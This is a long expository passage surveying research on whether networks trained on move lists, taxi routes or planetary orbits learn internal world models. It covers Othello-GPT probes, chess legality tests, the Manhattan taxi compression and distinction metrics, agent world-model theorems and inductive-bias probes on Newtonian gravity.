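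The new labels also made the board easier to edit. To change one square, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activity at each layer, pointing in that square's "mine" or "theirs" direction. The average error was 0.10, compared with 0.02 when they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that a network's variables need not be the ones we expect. Without the new labels, the linear probe's failure would have looked like evidence that the network has no simple representation of the board.

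Identifying the empty squares is less impressive than the rest of the result, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name has appeared in the list, and a linear function of the input can detect that. Under the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues published in 2025, this part of the board doesn't count as learned. Disc ownership is different because it depends on the order of the moves and on which discs each move trapped.

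Nanda and colleagues also found that the board doesn't account for everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods may work late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. A perfect predictor of random play can also ignore any disc whose colour no longer affects a future move, and such discs become more common as the board fills up. But the network still used the board late in the game. When the researchers edited it, the predictions changed as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors.

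### One rule or many local ones

None of this shows how the network works out the board. A person would replay the game and update the position after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this for a whole game, because it would need one layer per move. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to reconstruct the position from the whole list in a few steps.

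In 2024 another group looked for those steps in individual neurons, and concluded that the network probably relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. One neuron in the second layer activates when the last move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The neuron doesn't apply this rule anywhere else on the board. Its response also doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. The internal board often changes back and forth in the early layers, as expected if it combines the outputs of many unreliable rules.

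The group found a similar pattern in how the network turns the board into moves. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line can make a move legal. Counting only neurons that each dealt with a single move, the group found that neurons in three of the later layers picked out about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average. The group couldn't rule out that the network also contains a more compact method.

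On both readings, the network computes a board and uses it to predict moves. The readings differ on whether the network has one rule for trapping discs that applies everywhere, or hundreds of rules that each cover a small area. The experiment without C5 can't distinguish between them, because games with other openings contain the same local arrangements of discs. The unreachable boards are better evidence for a general rule, but each was made by editing one disc, so most lines on them would still have matched patterns that local rules cover.

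A better test would remove a local arrangement from the training games in one part of the board and keep it everywhere else. A network with a general rule should still predict correctly there, while one with local rules should fail. Researchers could also build a program from the rules they have found and check whether it makes the same rare mistakes as Othello-GPT. Without looking inside the network, they could compare its predictions after two different sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

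In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found some structure that the squares share. A linear probe uses 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on 64 squares. Their probe instead has a code of 52 numbers for each square, a code of two numbers for each label, and a shared rule for combining them. It used little more than half as many fitted numbers as the linear probe and still classified 99% of squares correctly. About 60% of the squares with the most similar codes were true neighbours on the board. Two control probes, one fitted to random boards and one to artificial activity, showed this pattern much less clearly.

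So the network does not store the 64 squares as unrelated items. But Lee and colleagues do not claim that it computes with these codes, and a collection of local rules could store its results in a shared format. They also had to know in advance that a board consists of squares and discs, because their probe can find only the kind of structure they build into it. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues argue that Othello-GPT has a world model but also uses brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

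Othello is too complicated to show which statistics of the games give the internal board its shape. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a simpler case. Its networks read the steps of a random walk on a grid (left, right, up or down) that has to end at a fixed point after 20 steps. The probabilities of future steps depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps taken. Linear probes could read both from the transformers after the first attention step, before later parts turned them into probabilities for the next step. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but had no separate stage of this kind. Whether a network forms a tidy internal map therefore depends partly on its type, even when the task requires the same information.

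### Seven language models, and chess

Yuan and Søgaard extended the Othello experiments to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they conclude that the models learn the layout of the board as well as how to play, and report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". The paper has no separate results for unsupervised grounding. It measures how often the models predict illegal moves, how similar the features of different models are, and which squares lie closest together in those features. The comparison between models is unsupervised because it needs no labelled boards, and it is useful evidence that different networks arrive at similar arrangements of the squares. But the networks recover the layout only "up to isomorphism", which means that the relations between squares are right but don't identify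 which square is which. This structural correspondence doesn't supply referential grounding.

Chess is a harder test because it has six kinds of pieces and more complicated rules. According to *Chess-World-Model* (2026), research on networks trained on chess moves began before Othello-GPT. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes later work in which linear probes recovered the positions of the pieces, and the network also estimated how strong the players were. Strength is a fact about the people behind the text, and estimating it helps prediction because strong players choose different moves from weak ones.

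Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether chess networks reliably predict legal moves outside ordinary games. They trained 24 networks, and those with the largest training sets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. A program then played White against each network, choosing the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a network trained to predict the next token of 10 million random games, it succeeded from 97% of 1,000 starting sequences. When the network also chose White's moves, with any illegal ones replaced, it made an illegal reply from 17% of the starting sequences.

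A network trained on 16 million human games did better. The program beat it from only about 39% of the starting sequences, but from 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. The network had learned from human games to predict sensible moves in familiar positions, which conceals gaps in what it has learned about the rules. None of the 24 networks predicted a legal move after every legal sequence.

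Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board they could read from a network and the moves it predicted. In one test, the opposing program tried to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. When networks trained only to predict the next token on the largest collections made illegal moves in this test, more than 80% of those moves were also illegal on the probe's board. This seems to conflict with the Othello interventions, but Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, where the choice of move is nearly complete. Their result therefore leaves open whether earlier layers used the board.

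### What the lists leave open

Even a flawless Othello network would leave part of the board undetermined. Reflecting the board in the diagonal from A1 to H8, which passes through the two white starting discs, swaps the black discs on D5 and E4, so the starting position stays the same. The reflection also keeps straight lines straight, so it turns every legal game into another legal game. Each move's column and row numbers are swapped, so F5 (column 6, row 5) becomes E6 (column 5, row 6). Reflecting the board in the other long diagonal or rotating it 180 degrees also keeps every game legal.

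| Change to the board | A legal start to a game | Corners that change places |
|---|---|---|
| None | F5, D6, C3, D3 | None |
| Reflection in A1–H8 | E6, F4, C3, C4 | A8 and H1 |
| Reflection in A8–H1 | D3, C5, F6, F5 | A1 and H8 |
| Half-turn | C4, E3, F6, E6 | A1 and H8, A8 and H1 |

GNOME's *Example game first moves*, a help page for a computer version of the game, notes that the four possible opening moves are equivalent by symmetry. If the players choose at random among the legal moves, the four games in the table are also equally likely, because they offer the same number of choices at every step. The first two moves of each game have probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Even an endless supply of such games would not show which of two opposite corners is A1 and which is H8, or which of the other two is A8 and which is H1. The lists do rule out a left-to-right reflection, given this starting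 position, because it would turn the legal opening C4 into the illegal F4.

If we don't know the starting position, we lose even that information. The openings that Li and colleagues report, C5, D6, E3 and F4, fit the mirror image of the usual starting position. They would also fit the usual position if someone had numbered the rows from the other end, and the lists of moves would be the same in both cases. The lists don't determine the colours either. If White moved first and every disc had the opposite colour, each list would still describe a legal game. The labels "mine" and "theirs" would still be correct, but "black" and "white" would not.

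Probes can't supply what is missing, because their labels come from the experimenter. Suppose an experimenter mistakenly thinks H1 names the corner everyone else calls A8, and likewise confuses every other pair of squares that the first reflection swaps. Replaying the games would then produce the mirror image of every position. A probe fitted to these positions would be exactly as accurate as the original, because it could assign the same directions in the network's activity to different squares. The interventions would work equally well. The network's activity supports claims about which squares are in line with each other and who owns the discs on them, but the experimenter decides which corner of an actual board each name refers to.

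It is fair to reply that nothing is missing for Othello as an abstract game, since reflecting the board does not affect play. The reflection matters if the lists record games on a particular physical board, perhaps one with a clock beside the H column.

Records of human games can break the symmetry, because people have habits. In the larger of the two championship collections that Li and colleagues used, every game begins with F5. A predictor trained on that collection has to give F5 a probability near 1 and the other three openings almost none, although all four are equivalent under the rules. It could then distinguish H8 from the other corners as the one nearest to the usual first move.

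This preference for F5 may come from the people who kept the records, not from the players. A later comparison found that about 27% of the games in the smaller collection also appear, move for move, in the larger one. The figure rises to 72% if reflected and rotated games count as the same, so many identical games seem to have been recorded in different orientations in the two collections. A network could learn the preference for F5 perfectly and still have no information about where the first disc lay on the table. To learn that, it would need text connecting the moves to something else in the room, such as a reporter's remark that a player opened on the side nearest the clock.

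## Taxi routes in Manhattan and the gap between good and perfect prediction

The Othello network that learned from random games predicts legal moves almost perfectly, and its internal representation of the board helps determine those predictions. Other networks predict nearly as well without learning an accurate model of the world that their data describes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on driving directions in Manhattan. The networks predicted a legal turn almost every time, and most of their routes were valid, but a map reconstructed from their directions looked little like the real streets.

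Vafa and colleagues study worlds that can be described by a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states. In each state, a token is either invalid or leads to one next state. For driving directions, the state is the driver's current intersection and destination, and "north" is valid if a street leads north from that intersection. A model recovers the automaton if, after every valid text, the continuations it gives a positive probability are exactly the valid ones. They prove that a model does this if and only if, after every valid text, the next tokens it gives a positive probability are exactly the valid ones.

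A continuation is valid only if each of its tokens is valid where it occurs, and a model can generate the continuation only if it gives each token a positive probability at that point. So if the model and the automaton allow the same next tokens at every point, they allow the same continuations, however long. The converse also holds, because a next token is a continuation of length one.

This definition concerns only which texts a model can produce so, as with the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, we couldn't infer from a network's success what is happening inside it. Failure is more informative, because a network that tracked the state correctly and based all its predictions on it would succeed.

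### Why nearly perfect is different

Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can predict valid moves almost perfectly while ignoring the board. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A column is a valid move until it fills up. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows, and a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is open in 1,000 of 1,001 cases. All seven columns are open in (1,000/1,001)⁷ of the possible positions, or about 99.3%, and in those positions every move the model predicts is valid.

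Log loss hardly penalises a model for failing to track the board. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model's probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills, which usually happens after more than 6,500 of the game's 7,000 moves. Tracking the board lowers the loss only after that. An optimal predictor must still track it, but a network could get very close to the optimum without doing so.

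### Compression and distinction

A better test has to look more than one token ahead. In the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, two texts belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. The smallest automaton for a language has one state for each group, so for any two of its states, some continuation is valid from only one of them. That continuation may be longer than one token, so a next-token test can miss the difference. These groups resemble the causal states of computational mechanics, but they are defined by validity instead of probability.

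In a tiny version of the game with two columns, L and R, and two rows, both columns are still open after a single move in either one, so the positions after L and after R allow the same next moves. But the continuation LL is valid after R and invalid after L, because it would put three discs in the left column. The other minimal continuations that are valid after R but not after L are RLL and LRL. Vafa and colleagues call such a set of continuations the Myhill-Nerode boundary.

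They use boundaries to calculate two kinds of score:

- **Compression** tests two texts that lead to the same state, such as LR and RL. A model makes an error if it allows a continuation after one of them but not after the other.
- **Distinction** tests two texts that lead to different states, such as L and R. Recall is the share of the true boundary (here LL, RLL and LRL) that the model allows after R and rules out after L. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that correctly separates the two states.

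A model needs to do well on both compression and distinction. A model that always gives equal probabilities gets a perfect compression score because it never treats two texts differently, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every text as a unique case could have high distinction recall but a poor compression score.

Networks rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed if its probability is above 0.01. For the compression test, they sample 30 continuations that the network allows after the first text, and the pair fails if the network doesn't allow every one of them after the second.

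### The taxi experiment

New York's taxi records give the pickup and drop-off points of each ride but not the route, so Vafa and colleagues generated routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route is written as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker.

They made three training sets. The first contains 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contains 31 million shortest routes, found after randomly varying the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks through the streets.

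By the usual measures, all three networks did very well. On trips between pairs of points absent from training, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path network were as short as possible. Each network's top-ranked direction was legal nearly 100% of the time. A linear probe on the last layer correctly identified the current intersection in 91%, 92% and 99% of cases for the three networks, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

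The compression scores were much lower, at 0.10 for shortest paths, 0.05 for shortest paths with traffic and 0.50 for random walks. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly. But for half the states, it allowed different continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. So its predictions depended on earlier turns, even though a probe could recover the current location from its activity.

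The network's score of 0.50 is low because small errors at each step add up, not because it was wrong about half of the turns. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 25 turns, and each turn independently has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing a disagreement. A pair would then pass only 0.999⁷⁵⁰ of the time, or about 47%. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the random-walk network's compression score was 100%.

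The other two networks' scores also reflect the choice of test routes. Vafa and colleagues built the partial routes from random walks, which are rarely the shortest way to anywhere. A perfect predictor of the shortest-path data would give no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, because no training route contains one. Those data also don't determine what it should predict after a taxi has left the shortest path. So even a perfect predictor of these data could fail the test, because predicting them doesn't require knowing every legal turn.

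### Detours and a reconstructed map

Vafa and colleagues next tested what happens when a driver can't follow the suggested route. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left time to reach the destination. They did the same with the Othello networks, using random legal moves.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
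|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

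Routes in the shortest-path data average a little under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made the network fail. The random-walk network was much more robust. Even when 75% of its choices were replaced, 74% of its routes were valid. When the replacement was always the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, 51% were valid.

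The researchers also tried to draw a street map that would fit each network's directions. Their program kept the intersections in their real positions and used real streets wherever it could. When a route made an impossible turn, the program added a false street, choosing the one that allowed the most later turns. It also limited the length of streets and the number leaving each intersection. The map for the random-walk network included streets that passed over other streets, and some that ran east although the directions called them northwest.

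About 20% of the routes behind this map were invalid, because the researchers chose origins and destinations from all over Manhattan, not from the usual taxi trips. To check whether occasional random errors could explain the strange streets, they took correct routes and changed one direction in 20% of them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors aren't just random noise. Still, the network may not contain the strange map. Vafa and colleagues point out that the network's directions need not correspond to any fixed map, and the program that drew the map had to assume that they did.

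### What the Othello scores add

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed nearly all of these tests. This is useful evidence because the tests don't depend on a probe, which could have worked out the board itself. However, the compression test mainly covers openings, since two random games seldom reach the same position later on. The version trained on championship games did badly, although its top-ranked move was also usually legal.

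The same difference appears in the taxi results. In random walks and random games, any legal choice can occur, so the data show what the rules allow. Skilled players and efficient drivers skip most legal choices, so a network can predict what they do well without learning what would happen after an unusual choice. A large collection of text can therefore contain less information about how a world works than a smaller one that covers more of what can happen in that world.

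Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Changing the training task

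If training on next-token prediction does too little to make a network treat equivalent routes alike, a different training task might do more. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a small second network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's next final-layer activity from its current activity and the next token. The training penalises errors in both this prediction and next-token prediction.

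Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the final-layer activity at each position must be a belief state, in the broad sense of a summary of everything the past reveals about the future. The activity gives the probabilities for the next token. For each possible token, the second network then gives the next activity, which gives the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end of the text. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a transformer's final-layer activity will be a belief state.

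On the random-walk taxi data, the paper's method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. With detours at 75% of turns, the share of valid routes rose from 85% to 95%. A network trained to predict several tokens at once also reached 95%, but its compression score was 0.64.

The starting point of 0.65 is higher than the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues reported. Teoh and colleagues went through the training data six times instead of once, because they found that performance hadn't settled after one pass. Other differences between the two experiments could explain part of the gap, but unfinished training probably caused some of the original failure. If so, more training on the ordinary task improved compression more than the new task did.

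Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, used the harder shortest-path data. Their ordinary network had a compression score of 0.108, and 69.2% of its routes were valid with 1% detours. Training it to predict the next eight tokens raised these figures only slightly, to 0.114 and 71.6%. Also training its forecasts to match its internal activity after reading the intervening tokens gave the best results, 0.143 and 73.3%. But distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, so the network became somewhat worse at distinguishing different states.

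Suppose, for example, that the training data contain only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A simple model trained to predict two steps ahead learns that E comes two steps after A, and that both C and D lead to E. Zhong and colleagues found that this training strengthened the correct step from A to C, but also the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. In their tests on larger graphs, predicting four tokens at once made such illegal shortcuts several times more likely, though they remained very rare.

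Changing the network's design can have a larger effect. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, used problems written in STRIPS, a long-established planning language. A STRIPS state is a set of facts, and each action requires some facts, adds some and deletes others. For example, to stack block A on block B, a gripper must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top. Afterwards, A is on B and the gripper is empty.

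The networks read sequences of actions and classified each action as possible or impossible at that point. For a problem with eight blocks, they trained on sequences of up to 50 actions, not counting those that set up the problem. Two standard transformers classified every action correctly in more than 99% of these sequences, but in only 24% and 36% of new sequences of up to 200 actions. A third transformer used stick-breaking attention, which favours the most recent relevant action, and classified 99.8% of the longer sequences correctly. This form of attention suits STRIPS because whether a fact is true depends on the last action that changed it.

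Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted the rules from the networks and gave them to an ordinary planning program. With the rules from the short sequences, the program solved every test problem with eight blocks, even when the rules came from the standard transformers. So a network can contain enough information to reconstruct a correct world model and still make mistakes on longer texts.

This success doesn't show that ordinary text would be enough. The training data included impossible actions marked as impossible, whereas a list of taxi routes contains only possible turns. For the stick-breaking network, the researchers also added a special action for each fact, possible only when that fact was true. These actions provided the names of the facts, much as an experimenter's labels do when a probe is used to decode an Othello board.

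### A theorem about agents with goals

There is an older idea that systems that act need a model to perform well. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something within limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The theorem also counts a rule for choosing actions as a model, even a rule to do the same thing in every situation.

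Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem with a different notion of a model. Whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can interpret its states as beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs change consistently with what the system senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices. For example, if a heater that is always on happens to keep a greenhouse warm enough, the theorem applies to it even though it contains no useful information about the weather.

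Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more substantial result in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probability P that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time. The agent can observe the current state, has at least two actions available, and chooses its actions by a fixed rule after receiving a goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

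Under these assumptions, anyone who knows how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

for n greater than 1. Suppose that P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as possible (δ = 0.1) on goals of up to 51 steps. The error is then at most about 0.11. An agent that is only 10% as successful as the best one (δ = 0.9) still gives an error of at most 0.1 if it maintains that standard on goals of up to 501 steps.

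The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts, and the agent can aim for it to open either at most r times or more than r times in 100 attempts. The agent's first action shows which outcome it has chosen. The door will almost certainly open more than r times if r is 10, and at most r times if r is 50. A perfect agent switches between the two outcomes near r = 30, which shows that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when r is close to 30, because both outcomes are then about equally likely. If it chose wrongly when r was 10 or 50, it would fail far more often than the theorem allows.

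Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the assumptions by failing completely at some goals. In a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. The researchers point out that the theorem shows the agent's choices contain this information, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

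### Why the theorem doesn't cover text prediction

A text predictor is trained to predict text, not to achieve goals. If the training routes came from drivers who often got lost, a good predictor would have to predict their wrong turns. Log loss is also an average over the text people happen to produce, so mistakes in rare situations raise it only slightly. The theorem rules out such gaps by requiring a minimum level of success on every goal in a large set.

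Richens and colleagues prove that their result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the exact transition probabilities. This exception does not apply directly to next-token prediction, because the agent only has to pick the best action, while a predictor has to give the right probabilities. As the belief-state examples showed, getting those probabilities right may require information about the distant past.

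The taxi networks look more like agents, because each route begins with a destination. If they met the theorem's conditions, they would have to contain a flawless map, even if their failure rate were high. Every legal turn in this Manhattan has a certain result, so P is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. But the networks' success rates are averages over trips that each have a single destination. The theorem also requires success at goals such as returning to an intersection many times and taking a particular street each time, and Vafa and colleagues didn't train or test the networks on such goals.

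Another obstacle is the assumption that the agent can observe the current state, because a reader of text has to infer what is happening. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for agents that see their current state but not which of several worlds they are in. If two worlds require different actions at the same point, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories there. Recovering the rules of either world also requires the agent's memory to contain enough information to predict how well it would do on a further set of goals, chosen to test what each action leads to.

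Language models that are trained further on multi-step tasks come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. But if researchers extracted a world model from one of them, they would still need to find out how much of it came from the text and how much from practicing the tasks.

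## Planetary orbits, which two different models predict well

The taxi networks predicted well even though no sensible map fitted their directions. Planetary orbits raise a different problem, because there are two good models of an orbit and both predict where the planet will be. In the early 1600s, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse, with the sun at a point inside it called a focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

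F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the sun's mass, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration towards the sun, Gm₂/r².

Someone with a list of past positions can use either model to predict the next one. Kepler's method is to fit an ellipse to the whole list and continue along it. Newton's method needs only the last two positions, provided that the time step is short and we know the sun's mass:

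next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

At each time step, the planet repeats its last movement with a small correction for the sun's pull. Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1, Gm₂ is 1 and the time step is 0.2. The planet moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0), where its acceleration is (−1, 0). Newton's method gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as the next position, while continuing around the circle gives (0.9801, 0.1987). A shorter time step would make the difference smaller.

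The two models therefore make the same predictions for a single planet, so a list of its positions can't show which one a predictor uses. They differ on new problems. Newton's laws also apply to cannonballs, tides and flights to the moon, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. We can't use Kepler's ellipses to work out the force on a planet, or what would happen to it near a second star.

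### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test of which world model a network has learned. They train the network a little further (fine-tuning) on a new task, using so few examples that many rules would fit them. The network's predictions for other cases then show which rules it favors, known as its inductive bias. If it has learned a particular world model, those predictions should depend on the state of that world.

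One of the worlds they tested is a row of five positions. A walker starts at the left end, and each token moves it left (L), moves it right (R) or leaves it where it is (S). The researchers first trained networks to predict the next token in random walks. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of each network on 100 walks, each with the label of its final position. The walks RRL and RS both end at the second position, so a network whose inductive bias follows the walker's position should give them the same label, even if it was fine-tuned on only one of them.

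Repeating this with 100 sets of examples gives two scores. The first measures how reliably the network makes the same prediction for two inputs in the same state. The second measures how well it distinguishes inputs in different states. Two positions will have the same random label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. As with the compression and distinction scores for the taxi networks, a network needs to do well on both.

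On the five-position row, the transformer's top-ranked token was always legal, but the model scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing between states. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. In Othello, the transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

The networks tended to confuse states that allow the same next tokens. For example, the walker can make all three moves from the second, third and fourth positions. The transformer's score for distinguishing positions was 0.63 when they allowed the same moves and 0.71 when they didn't. For Othello boards, the corresponding scores were 0.46 and 0.63. All five types of network tested showed this pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the networks other than the transformer to output the whole Othello board, it often got some discs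 wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

A perfect predictor has to distinguish some of these states. For example, the moves RR are legal from the second position but not from the fourth. The transformer distinguished them to some extent, since a network that always confused them would have scored 0.

The Othello scores are also hard to interpret. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, at least as well as the Othello-trained one on both measures. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to report whether Black or White had more discs, the one that had trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the other. Training on lists of moves had evidently given it useful information about the board, as the earlier interventions on Othello-GPT suggested. The random-label test sets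 a stricter requirement, because it measures whether a network relies on that information when it learns from a few examples.

### The wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

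The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small data sets in which each output was a simple function of the planet's Newtonian state, meaning the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. It did badly on our solar system after training on 1% of the true forces. In a test with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).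 The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the forces predicted by a simple predictor that received the true states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression always returns some formula, so it could easily return a different odd formula for each sample if the network's predictions were simply inaccurate. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the network contains five other laws, though they are good evidence that its predictions don't follow Newton's law.

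Another problem with the first experiment is that the planets' positions contain very little information about the size of the force. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow almost exactly the same orbit, although the force on the heavy one is greater. The fine-tuning data partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test system. A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it used pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies visibly circle a common centre, so their positions reveal their masses. The network still did badly, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

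Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates correlated with the true forces at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of one mass, and after fine-tuning, information about the planets' speed and distance was harder to read from the network.

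However, a linear probe may be able to find the acceleration in any network that predicts orbits well. Rearranging the formula for Newton's method gives

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

When the time step is short, the acceleration is nearly a linear function of two positions in the input and the next position, which the network has to predict anyway. The Mess3 experiment has a similar problem, because a probe could recover the belief state from the next-letter probabilities. A probe on the raw input reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the network had computed something useful, but it may have been predicting the next position rather than applying a law of gravity. Internò and colleagues show that the fine-tuning results don't prove that information about force was missing, but they don't show that the network would use this information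 when learning something new.

### Coordinates, noise and context length

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original network's failure to choices in its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given each its own token. Every token starts training with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

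Liu and colleagues examined the token vectors of the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe could read the true coordinates from them with an R² of about 0.86. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using the probe's estimates, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. In smaller experiments with an object swinging back and forth along a line, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the amount of training data, D:

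1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the left side by about 2.5, and the network then needs about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes each position less precise.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. But the original network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have been able to use the information in its tokens. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that it could have stored a better map in a form that a linear probe can't read.

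Liu and colleagues solved this by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this too but found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that one reason was the way errors build up. When a network predicts a long stretch of an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies off to infinity. They reduced the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With the best level of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted more accurately than the best token networks for every amount of training data tested.

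These networks learned from simpler orbits, each with one planet and a sun fixed at the centre. Liu and colleagues varied the context length, which is the number of recent positions a network could use. They then fitted linear probes for the force and for the geometry of the ellipse, including its length, width and the direction of the planet's closest approach to the sun.

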